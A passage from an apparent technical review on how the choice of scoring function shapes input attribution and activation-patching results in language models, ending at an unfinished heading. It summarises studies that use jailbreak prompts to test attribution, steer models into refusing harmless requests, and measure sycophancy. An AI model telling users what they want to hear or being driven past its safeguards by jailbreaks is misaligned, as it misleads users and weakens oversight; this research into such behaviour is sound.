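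The two studies tested different kinds of invariance, so this result need not contradict the results on concept vectors, even though the scores for symbolic induction heads correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with the AIE scores that define function vectors. Yang and colleagues changed the words and kept the format. Opiełka and colleagues also found that function vectors separated concepts within a format, but this separation broke down when the format changed. The same heads could therefore encode a rule independently of the specific words while still depending on the prompt's format.

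Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested more directly whether symbolic induction heads work independently of specific words, by copying their outputs between prompts with no words in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one example raised accuracy on the ABA rule to 83%, whether or not the prompts shared words. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, copying was only 69% and 52% as effective when the prompts shared no words, so those heads also carry information about the words themselves.

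Wessel also showed that the abstract heads depend on the retrieval heads to produce an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a function vector raised accuracy on ABA prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% with the retrieval heads disabled. A score based on the final word therefore reflects both the heads that select the role and those that turn it into a word, and we need the contrast between prompts to tell them apart.

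Whether a model develops an abstract representation can depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on similar sequences. In some training sets, any word could play either role. In others, each word appeared only as A or only as B, so a model could learn the roles word by word. Models trained on either kind of data answered nearly all ordinary test problems correctly. Li and Webb then swapped the two roles' average activations. In 98% of cases, models trained on the first kind of data switched to the opposite rule's answer, while models trained on the second kind almost never did.

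## How does the choice of score change which input words get the credit?

Input attribution divides the credit for a response's score among the words of the prompt. Changing the score can move credit to other words, even if the model, prompt and response stay the same. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer formally and asks whether Chicago is in Canada. The chatbot replies "That is incorrect", but without the word "formally" it would have replied "No". "Canada" should get credit whether the score measures the exact wording or just the denial, but "formally" should get credit only if it measures the exact wording.

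### Adding up gradients along a path

The simplest gradient method measures how sensitive the score is to each word of the actual prompt. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where this fails. A small network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. A similar failure occurs in a language model when the score is the probability of an answer that is already nearly certain.

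Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline that represents missing information. For text, this can be a vector of zeros in place of each word. The researcher moves from the baseline to the real input in small equal steps and computes the gradient at every step. Each number in a word's vector gets credit equal to its total change multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

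IG(i) = [x(i) − x′(i)] × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

Here F is the target score, x(i) is the real value, x′(i) is the baseline value, and α runs from 0 to 1. A word's credit is the sum over all the numbers in its vector. In the small network, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the input changes by 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the entire change in the output. The credits always add up in this way, a property called completeness:

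Σ IG(i) = F(x) − F(x′)

The score therefore determines what quantity is divided among the input words. This quantity can be a rise in a logit, a log-probability or a probability.

Log-probability and probability rank input words the same way under a single gradient, but they can rank them differently along a path, because the probability changes along it. Suppose word A raises the log-probability of the answer from −6 to −3 in the first half of the path, and word B raises it from −3 to −1 in the second half. Log-probability gives A more credit (3 versus 2), while probability gives B more (about 0.32 versus 0.05).

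| Target score | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

A ranks first when the score is log-probability, but B does when the score is probability. When B starts to affect the score, the answer is already 20 times as likely as it was at the baseline, so the same rise in log-probability adds far more probability than it would at the baseline.

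### Removing words and measuring the change

Removal methods treat the model as a black box. In the simplest, leave-one-out, the researcher removes one part of the prompt at a time and records how far the score falls. If the target is one fixed token, log-probability and probability always give the same ranking, because both rank the parts by how unlikely the token becomes without them.

Leave-one-out misses parts that can replace each other. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so neither gets credit. Shapley values, from game theory, address this by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging the effect of each part. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, so researchers sample them. LIME, another common method, removes random combinations of parts, fits a linear regression to the resulting scores,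 and uses the coefficients as the credits.

These methods can assign credit differently even for the same score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are both 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half. Leave-one-out would give each a full 1, since setting either input to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the Integrated Gradients and Shapley results somewhat subjective. To measure how the choice of score affects credit, a researcher therefore has to keep the method fixed.

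### Three scores for the same token

Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients to attribute each answer token's logit, log-probability and probability to the words of the prompt.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
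| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. On average, any two scores agreed on only two or three of the five most important prompt tokens. Log-probability and probability agreed least. All three scores are token-exact, so a large disagreement between two attributions doesn't by itself show that one of them captures meaning and the other captures wording.

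Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many expert blocks. The model can switch experts as the input moves along the path, and the gradient doesn't capture the resulting jump in the output. In a test on 60 of the questions with 200 steps, the credits differed from the true change in the logit by a median of 47%. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the error to 17%. Nguyen does not report how well two estimates for the same score would agree, so we can't tell how much of the reordering comes from the choice of score. The credits were still far from random, since deleting tokens in order of credit worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the target tokens.

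### Credit for the model's own words

When the target is a single token in the middle of an answer, the model's input includes the words it has already written. In Nguyen's experiment, these words received 29% of the total credit (counting negative credit as positive), compared with 25% for the question and 10% for the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start-of-text token, which tends to receive credit despite carrying no content.

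Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and the attribution gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary and little to the source document. The document may still have contributed to the error, because the preceding words may themselves depend on it. The attribution measures only how well those words predict the next token. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a result that the document had nothing to do with the error.

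Nguyen also held the earlier words of the answer fixed and divided the credit among the prompt tokens only. The new ranking correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and the top five tokens overlapped by 0.56. Whether the model's own words could receive credit therefore affected the ranking about as much as the choice between a logit and a probability.

### Scoring a whole response

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison of token-exact and similarity-based scores. Its method, MExGen, removes parts of a long prompt and measures the effect on the whole response. It starts with sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and repeats the process. One version, C-LIME, follows LIME but removes at most three parts at a time. Another, L-SHAP, computes Shapley values using only combinations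 of neighbouring parts.

MExGen needs a function that turns a response into a number, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried six. They compared how the functions ranked the parts of the input for two older models, using 1,000 examples for each. DistilBART (306 million parameters) summarised news articles, and Flan-T5-Large (770 million) answered questions about a paragraph of text. The last two columns show how well each function's ranking agreed with Log Prob's, using C-LIME.

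| Function | What it measures | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the original response's tokens, given the changed prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Sim | Similarity of the embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of the old and new responses | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| BERT | Similarity of the two responses' individual tokens, each represented in context | 0.58 | 0.39 |
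| Log NLI | Log-odds that each response entails the other, according to a separate model | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| BART | Average log-probability that a second model gives the original response after reading the new one | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| SUMM | Much the same as BART, but based on log-odds | 0.46 | 0.39 |

L-SHAP gave similar correlations with Log Prob, between 0.40 and 0.57. The five functions that compare texts correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.63 to 0.95 across both models and both methods.

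Rank correlation treats every position in the ranking equally, including the many phrases that hardly matter. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the credits, which depends mostly on the largest credits. For the questions, the cosine similarity between Log Prob and the other functions with C-LIME was 0.82 to 0.86, although the rank correlations were below 0.4. The answer to such a question usually depends on a few words of the paragraph, and the functions probably all gave those words high credit while ranking the rest differently. This resembles the results for circuits, where the strongest components were mostly the same under different scores. For the summaries, the cosine similarity was lower, at 0.58 to 0.72, so the functions also gave different credit to parts that mattered.

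Log Prob differs from the other five functions in a second way, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Log Prob measures how likely the original response would be given the changed prompt, while the other five use a new response that the model writes to that prompt. The models always chose the most likely next token, so removing a phrase could make the original response less likely without changing the output. In that case, only Log Prob would give the phrase credit.

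The results for BART and SUMM suggest that this second difference matters a lot. Both scores use the probability of the original response's exact words, and for the summaries the second model was DistilBART itself. But their rankings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.47 with Log Prob, compared with 0.63 to 0.83 with Sim, BERT and Log NLI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because BART and SUMM tolerate some rewording. A model given a paraphrase of the original response will assign the original a fairly high probability.

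The similarity functions are also somewhat sensitive to wording. In a diagram of MExGen, the original answer to where Beyoncé was born is "She was born and raised in Houston". The shorter answer "She was born in Houston" scores only 0.4 out of 1, although it answers the question equally well. The words "and raised" would get credit for an answer they did not affect.

### Which attribution is best depends on the test

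Monteiro Paes and colleagues then evaluated each scoring function's attributions with several of the scoring functions. They removed the highest-ranked phrases first, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the evaluation score fell. Attributions generally did best when evaluated with the function that produced them. In an earlier version of the study, which used 100 news articles, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern for two of the three evaluation scores.

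Log Prob did well under all the evaluation scores, including BERT, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it whenever a model's probabilities are available. This is evidence that a token-exact score doesn't necessarily pick the wrong words. Most of the phrases that made the exact summary likely also changed the summary when they were removed. Log Prob may also have an advantage unrelated to meaning, since it registers small effects that don't show up in the text. But little in either task would have made the model vary its style. Log Prob could do worse if the prompt included an instruction such as "answer formally".

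A ranking has a partly built-in advantage when it is evaluated with the same score that produced it. Leave-one-out gives the top rank to the part whose removal lowers that score most, so no other ranking can do better on the first removal. This would hold even if the score measured something useless, such as the number of commas in the response.

Nguyen argues that an attribution should be evaluated with the same score it explains. This is the right test of a method because it shows whether the credits accurately describe that score. For example, it can show that Integrated Gradients gives poor estimates on a particular model, or that C-LIME is better than ordinary LIME. It can't show which score a researcher should have explained.

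Matching scores can also distort comparisons with methods that don't use the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 model to rank the phrases that were most important for its own summary. They compared this ranking with C-LIME's on news articles, using the area under the curve of falling scores (higher is better).

| Score for C-LIME and for the test | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
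|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| BART | 15.4 | 12.4 |

The model's ranking was half as good as C-LIME's under the Log Prob score but about 80% as good under the BART score. Unlike the model, C-LIME could use these scores.

Tests that delete text have a further problem. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data, not because the deleted part was important. This applies to language models too, since articles with missing phrases are often ungrammatical.

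### What readers' ratings measure

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 employees of a large technology company, all self-described machine learning practitioners, to compare attributions. The participants read a news article and DistilBART's summary of it, then saw two versions of the article with the important passages highlighted, one based on BERT and the other on Log Prob. When asked which version better explained how the model had produced the summary, participants favoured BERT in 57% of answers and Log Prob in 35%, and rated the two identical in the rest. They also preferred BERT in general, by 64% to 31%.

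The participants could not see what the model would have written without a highlighted passage, so they could only judge whether the passage looked like a sensible basis for the summary. If a model relied on an odd cue, such as the position of a name in the first line, an accurate attribution would highlight that cue and probably get a low rating. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar case with a photo of a butterfly on a leaf, where some of the credit went to the leaf. Someone who expected all of it to go to the butterfly would count this as an error, even though the network may have used the leaf to recognise the insect.

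Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured perceived fidelity, but they still conclude that in some cases nothing may be lost by seeing only a model's text instead of its probabilities. The ratings don't support this conclusion for accuracy, because Log Prob gave more dependable attributions in the removal tests. Participants also rated C-LIME as more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two performed almost identically in those tests. Such ratings are useful for deciding what to show users, but they can also depend on how an explanation divides the text. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose which passages receive credit, and participants found explanations made with it more useful than MExGen's.

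### Embeddings, judges and outside checks

Several newer methods attribute free-form responses without relying on their exact words. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit for an AI search engine's answer among its sources. In one of its scores, a language-model judge rates from 0 to 1 how well a set of sources answers the question. The paper's own method splits the answer into key points, merges duplicates and has a language model rate how relevant each source is to each point. Rewording the answer should hardly affect these ratings. But a source can be relevant to a point that the model took from elsewhere, so a relevance rating is weaker evidence that the source influenced the answer than a change in the answer when the source is removed.

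*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation. It trains a separate network to score how well sentences in a prompt and a response fit together, then uses those scores to find influential sentences without running the original model again. The scores therefore reflect patterns in the model's past outputs and don't measure a sentence's effect on the response.

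When a model samples its responses, removing an input word and running the model again changes the score partly by chance. *llmSHAP* (2025) averages the score over several samples and warns that some of the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values can fail when the outputs are random. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids generating new responses by using the probability of the exact original response, which makes the score precise but ties it to one wording. It treats a prompt token as unknown instead of deleting it, so the prompt keeps its length.

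*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) goes furthest in testing a similarity score against outcomes other than similarity. Its method, ConceptX, gives credit only to content words, such as nouns and verbs. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new response and a target, which can be the original response or a word such as "harmful". The paper's main test of faithfulness is circular because it also uses embedding similarity, but other tests in the paper use a different measure of success.

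One experiment used 1,113 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model give harmful answers. The word with the most credit was removed from each prompt, then Mistral 7B answered again and a separate safety model judged the new answer.

| How the removed word was chosen | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No word removed | 46.3% |
| At random | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP, a token-level method | 31.2% |
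| ConceptX, similarity to the original response | 28.1% |
| ConceptX, similarity to the word "harmful" | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to pick the word | 23.3% |

Both ConceptX rows use a version that replaces absent words with neutral ones when computing the credits. A version that deletes them instead reached 24.2%. Removing a random word also stopped some attacks, so part of every improvement comes from damaging the prompt. ConceptX still did better than random removal, and the judging did not use a similarity-based score.

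The comparison with TokenSHAP is weak evidence about the choice of score because ConceptX, unlike TokenSHAP, also ignores function words, which can make its attributions worse. Amara and colleagues removed the top-ranked word from film reviews and measured how much the sentiment changed. TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX when the attributions came from Gemma 3 4B, probably because words such as "not" and "no" matter for sentiment and ConceptX leaves them out.

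The two ConceptX rows in the table differ only in the target, so they isolate the effect of the score. Using a target that names the property of interest made the results slightly worse, and the same happened with sentiment. Such a target helped in a third test, where the prompts contained "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and the task was to find the gender word. ConceptX ranked that word first nearly twice as often when the target was "woman" or "man" as when it was the original response. A response shaped by a gender stereotype may well resemble the word "woman", but instructions for a crime need not resemble the word "harmful". Measuring similarity to the name of a property is therefore a poor substitute for using a judge to check whether the response has that property.

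## Can components be found for behaviour spread over a whole response?

Like input attribution, activation patching can score a whole response instead of a single token. Some behaviours require this. A model can refuse a request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with "That isn't something I'll do" or with a paragraph about safety. Flattering feedback on a poem might praise the imagery in one sentence and the rhythm in the next, and never mention a flaw. A poem doesn't have to contain any particular word. A logit difference between two fixed tokens can't measure these behaviours, so researchers have either looked for a convenient stand-in or scored many tokens at once.

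### Stand-ins for refusal and flattery

Researchers usually use stock phrases as a proxy for refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) counted a reply to a harmless request as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot". This test would count "I'm sorry to hear that. Here's how to fix it" as a refusal but miss "That isn't something I'll do". For harmful requests, they used a judge model instead, because a reply can be safe without containing any of the phrases. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also used phrases for harmless requests and a judge for harmful ones.

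A phrase search needs a finished response, but the probabilities of the first token are available before the model writes anything. Cheng and colleagues collected the tokens most likely to begin a refusal, such as "I", and added up their probabilities to get P. Their refusal score is log(P/(1 − P)). They used it to choose a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations to make refusal more or less likely. P covers several openings, so it is a simple class probability. But it ignores everything after the first token, so it also includes the probability of helpful responses that begin with "I", such as "I'd be happy to help".

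Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, often uses questions with a right answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) subtracts the next-token score of the wrong answer the user suggested from the score of the correct answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user challenges it. These measures work for factual questions, but they can't be applied to feedback on a poem, which has no correct answer.

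### Comparing two whole responses

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no stand-in. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) starts with two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?" The model answers both, choosing the most likely next token at each step, and the researchers store the responses. They use a judge model to confirm that one is in verse and the other is not.

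The researchers then run the prose prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the verse prompt. They don't let the model write a new answer. Instead, they feed it each stored response and record the probability it gives to every successive token. The head's score is

s(head) = log P(verse response | prose prompt, head patched) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, head patched)

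They average this score over all pairs of prompts and rank the heads by the average. The formula doesn't subtract the value without the patch, but that value is the same for every head, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking.

The score sums over tokens, so small effects on many tokens can add up. If a patch makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the log-probability of the response rises by 4.9. A patch that raises only the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 3.9. A score based only on the first token would miss most of the effect of the patch that changes all 100.

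The score covers the whole response, but it is still token-exact. If patching a head makes the model write a different poem about truth from the stored one, the head gets credit only to the extent that the patch also makes the stored poem more likely. This often happens, because a head that promotes short lines should make most poems more likely. But a head that promotes the word "river" also gets credit if the stored poem contains that word. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem when the poems use different words, but not when the responses share wording, for example if every refusal begins with "I'm sorry".

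The opening of a response probably affects the score most. By the third line of the stored poem, the model already has two lines of verse in its context and would probably predict a third even without the patch.

Having a judge rate new responses after every patch would avoid the dependence on exact words. But in an earlier workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues point out that such ratings are costly and give only coarse feedback. For a model with 1,600 heads and 50 prompts, the judge would have to rate 80,000 responses. Most single-head patches would probably not change its rating, whereas the log-likelihood reflects even slight shifts.

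Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore select heads with the log-likelihood and use a judge only to test them. This avoids the circularity of evaluating input attributions with the same score that produced them.

### How well the selected heads steer a model

GCM was tested on Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B, with 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. In the refusal task, one prompt in a pair might ask how to plant a flower and the other how to plant a bomb, and the aim was to make the model refuse the harmless request. In the flattery task, the user wrote "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" and asked for a critique, and the aim was to make the model more critical when the user loved the haiku. In the third task, the aim was to turn prose into verse.

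After ranking the heads, they changed the outputs of the top-ranked ones in three ways. The first adds the average difference between the head's outputs on the two kinds of prompt. The second replaces the head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts. The third, ReFT, trains a small edit to produce the contrasting response. They tried 12 proportions of heads, from 1% to 100%, and 10 strengths. A response counted as a success only if the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave it top marks for the intended property, relevance and fluency.

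They also tried attribution patching and knockouts, two faster or simpler versions of GCM. Knockouts set a head's output to zero instead of using the contrasting prompt. For comparison, they chose heads at random or with probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of response. The table shows the average success rate over all models, tasks, shares and strengths.

| How the heads were chosen | Adding the difference | Overwriting | Trained edit | Overall |
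|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong. With the best setting that used fewer than 10% of the heads, adding the difference succeeded on at least 94% of prompts in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception was refusal in SOLAR, at 64%. These success rates are probably too high, because they are the highest of many results on the same 50 prompts that the researchers had used to choose the heads.

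The best heads for steering depend partly on the steering method. Patching clearly beat probes only when the researchers added the difference. For verse, patching did better with that method (0.36 against 0.15), but probes did better when the researchers overwrote the output (0.30 against 0.16).

As with function and concept vectors, the comparison with probes doesn't isolate the effect of a token-exact score, because only one of the two rules is causal. The probes may also have had too little data. They were validated on a fifth of the examples, which is about 20 responses if all 50 pairs went into the dataset. With so few, many heads would have tied.

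### What the judge counts as success

To check the judge, one person labelled about 200 examples for each of its five types of rating. The judge agreed with this person on 82% of the examples for flattery, 84% for refusal, 95% for verse, 89% for relevance and 82% for fluency. Verse is probably the easiest to judge because its form is visible on the page. With only one annotator, the study couldn't measure how often people would disagree with each other.

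The judge's questions were also looser than the task names suggest. For refusal, the judge decided whether the steered response expressed more hesitation than the original. A model could therefore succeed by hesitating and then answering, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that several responses did this.

For flattery, the judge decided whether the steered response pointed out more flaws, but more criticism doesn't necessarily mean less flattery. The two prompts differed only in whether the user loved or hated the haiku, so the selected heads may carry the user's opinion. Steering them could make the model respond as if the user hated the haiku, which would still be agreeing with the user.

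In a supplement, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also measured refusal by searching for stock phrases. They found their judge-based measure more conservative, and argue that phrase searches can overestimate refusal by confusing style with behaviour. In one example, the steered model declined to write a speech promoting peace with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot fulfill this request", which a phrase search would count as a refusal.

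The judge-based measure also requires relevance and fluency, and it compares each response with the original. A response that repeats "I'm sorry" until it becomes nonsense would pass a phrase search but fail on fluency. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show how many phrase matches were false refusals. The supplement also doesn't show which heads a phrase-based score would select, because the researchers changed only how they rated responses after steering.

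### Does successful steering locate the behaviour?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then tried their best settings on prompts from other datasets. Success rates ranged from 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for flattery, depending on the model. The flattery prompts came from experts sharing an opinion about their field, quite unlike requests to critique a haiku. The low flattery figures would make sense if the heads mainly carry a user's feelings about a poem.

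On the original haiku prompts, steering a random 3% of the heads could also succeed every time. For some models and tasks, adding the unscaled difference to all the heads worked about as well as steering the selected ones. Steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. But steering the smallest sets found with GCM tended to reduce MMLU scores the most, while gently steering all the heads hardly reduced them.

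Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is located in the selected heads. The comparison with equally many random heads is better evidence, and it suggests that the score finds heads with more influence than average. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on only those heads to write verse or refuse.

### Following a refusal token by token

GCM is a method for finding places to steer a model. Cheng and colleagues trace what happens after steering Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their basic steering vector is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They add it at every token in one layer, then compare the steered run with an unsteered run on the same prompt.

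They go through the steered response one position at a time. At each position, both runs read the prompt and the steered response so far, and the researchers record the token that each run considers most likely. The score for that position is

m = logit of the steered run's token − logit of the unsteered run's token

If the two runs choose the same token, they skip the position. Otherwise, they use EAP-IG to estimate how much each connection moves the score from its unsteered value towards its steered value. They average the estimates over all positions and responses, and also repeat the procedure with the unsteered responses as the text.

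Suppose a steered response begins "I cannot help". Both runs predict "I", so the first position doesn't count towards the score. At the second, the steered run predicts "cannot" and the unsteered run "can", which is a difference in behaviour. At the third, both runs are given "I cannot". If the steered run then predicts "help" and the unsteered run "assist", this position counts too, although both runs are refusing. Unlike a fixed logit difference, the score adapts to the text, but it can't distinguish a change of wording from a change of behaviour.

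In Gemma, the two runs chose different tokens at 40,473 of 153,896 positions, about 113 per response. The KL divergence between the runs exceeded 5 at only 2,423 positions, about seven per response. Some of the other differences probably occur where the steered model still favours a refusal in the middle of a helpful answer, but many may have little to do with the decision to refuse.

The resulting circuits were fairly small. Cheng and colleagues needed 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen to recover 85% of the steering effect on the logit difference. These are percentages of the connections from the steering layer onwards, since steering can't affect earlier ones. The connections outside the circuits recovered almost none of the effect.

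The vector works mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, not which tokens they attend to. With steering, the models refused 97% to 100% of harmless requests. When the researchers kept the attention weights at their unsteered values, the models still refused 86% to 97%. When they instead kept the information that the heads pass on at its unsteered values, refusals fell to between 1% and 51%. These figures come from the phrase search, so they count only refusals in familiar words.

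### A second score for the same refusals

The steering vector affects the probabilities of all tokens, not just the top two. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues therefore tried a score that uses the entire distribution:

Directional KL = KL(unsteered ‖ patched) − KL(steered ‖ patched)

This score, unlike ordinary KL, is highest when a patch moves the model both towards the steered distribution and away from the unsteered one.

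This correction can make the score more dependent on wording. Suppose that after "I", the unsteered model gives a probability of 0.8 to "can" and 0.1 each to "cannot" and "won't". Steering swaps the probabilities of "can" and "cannot". Patch A does the same, while patch B swaps the probabilities of "can" and "won't". Both patches make a refusal equally likely.

| Score | Unsteered | Patch A ("cannot") | Patch B ("won't") |
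|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "cannot" minus "can" | −2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| KL from the unsteered run | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Directional KL | −1.46 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Probability of "cannot" or "won't" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Directional KL, like logit difference, gives patch B half as much credit as patch A because patch B doesn't reproduce the word the steered model produces.

In Gemma, circuits found with directional KL were about as faithful as those found with logit difference. Cheng and colleagues also tried counting only positions where the steered and unsteered distributions differed by at least a set threshold. A threshold of 1 made the circuits slightly more faithful, and a threshold of 5 made them slightly less so. Even the few positions with the largest differences were therefore enough to find a fairly good circuit. Directional KL and logit difference are both token-exact, and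 the appendix compares only how faithful the circuits are, not which connections they contain.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues also trained two other kinds of refusal vector for Gemma and Llama. They trained one to make the wanted responses more likely and the other on pairs of wanted and unwanted responses. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more.

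Overlap here means the number of shared connections divided by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives higher values than the Jaccard index. For two circuits of equal size, a 90% overlap is a Jaccard index of 0.82. Two random circuits, each with 10% of the connections, would overlap by about 10%, so a 90% overlap is far above chance. The circuits were also largely interchangeable. One vector's circuit recovered most of another vector's effect, whereas random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

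This is good evidence that different vectors can produce refusals through the same connections. The researchers used logit difference throughout, so they didn't test whether different scores would find the same circuit. Within each model, all the vectors also acted at the same layer. If the vectors led the model to refuse in the same stock phrases, part of the shared circuit could be responsible for those phrases.

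Nguyen and colleagues found that the components with the most effect on refusal can depend on how a model learns to refuse. They trained three base models on example answers, on answers with reasoning about safety, or on preferences between answers, then patched layers and components. In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention head had the dominant effect after training on example answers, but an MLP did after training with reasoning. In Qwen 3 8B, MLPs had the dominant effect after all three kinds of training.

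Some of these differences may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlations between the components' effects ranged from 0.39 to 0.93. Across two runs of the same Gemma model, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance, so the label that a refusal score is supposed to track was not entirely stable either.

### Verse depends on wording

A good score for refusal should give the same value to "I can't help with that" and "That isn't something I'll do". But a score that gives the same value to a poem and its prose paraphrase can't detect verse, because verse depends on the wording.

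A score for verse should respond to features such as line breaks and rhythm but ignore which poem the model writes. It should therefore treat all responses in verse as equivalent, rather than all responses with the same meaning. The judge in the GCM study grouped responses this way when it rated whether a response was in verse. GCM's own score can detect verse because it depends on wording, but it also depends on the particular poem. Averaging over many sampled poems would reduce that dependence while keeping the distinction between verse and prose.

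### Would a single token select the same heads?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave open whether signals from single tokens select the same places to steer as signals from long responses. Refusal would be the easiest case to test, because a first-token score already exists. A researcher could keep the same prompts and patches, rank the heads once by the first-token score and once by the log-likelihood of the responses, and compare the top 5% of each ranking. Steering each set of heads and having a judge rate the results would show whether any difference between the sets affects how well steering works.

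The two rankings might agree fairly well for refusal, since a refusal is often clear from the first few words. Cheng and colleagues got better results when they trained their steering vectors on the first 64 tokens of each response rather than all 512, and they attribute this to refusals appearing early. Agreement seems less likely for verse, because the first word of a poem could often begin a prose sentence too.

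Cheng and colleagues could make a similar comparison with the scores they already compute. Their method scores every connection separately at each position, so they could build one circuit from the first position where the steered and unsteered runs differ and another from all later positions. If the circuits were similar, a single well-chosen token would be enough to find the components that produce a refusal. If they differed, the researchers could test whether the components added by the later positions affect the refusal itself or only the wording of the rest of the response.

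## How can a score that ignores wording be built?

Generative Causal Mediation scores whole responses, but it uses one fixed pair of responses for each pair of prompts, so a head gets credit only for changing the probability of those exact words. A score that ignores wording has to count every response with the intended meaning, including those the researcher didn't think of.

For a prompt x and a meaning class C, the score is the total probability of all responses s in the class:

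P(C | x) = Σ P(s | x), for all s in C

Here P(s | x) is the product of the response's token probabilities, including that of the token that ends it. The patching effect of a component is the change in this total:

Effect = P(C | x, component patched) − P(C | x)

For the question about Chicago, C contains every response that denies the claim, so a patch that only replaces one denial with another does not change the score.

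A judge's ratings fit the same scheme. If R(s) is the rating of response s, the expected rating is the sum of P(s | x) × R(s) over all responses. When the judge gives 1 to responses in the class and 0 to all others, the expected rating equals the class probability.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Kuhn and colleagues call the total probability of every wording of an answer intractable for free-form text. Sampling avoids the sum, because the share of sampled responses that belong to the class is an unbiased estimate of the class's probability.

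### Four constructions

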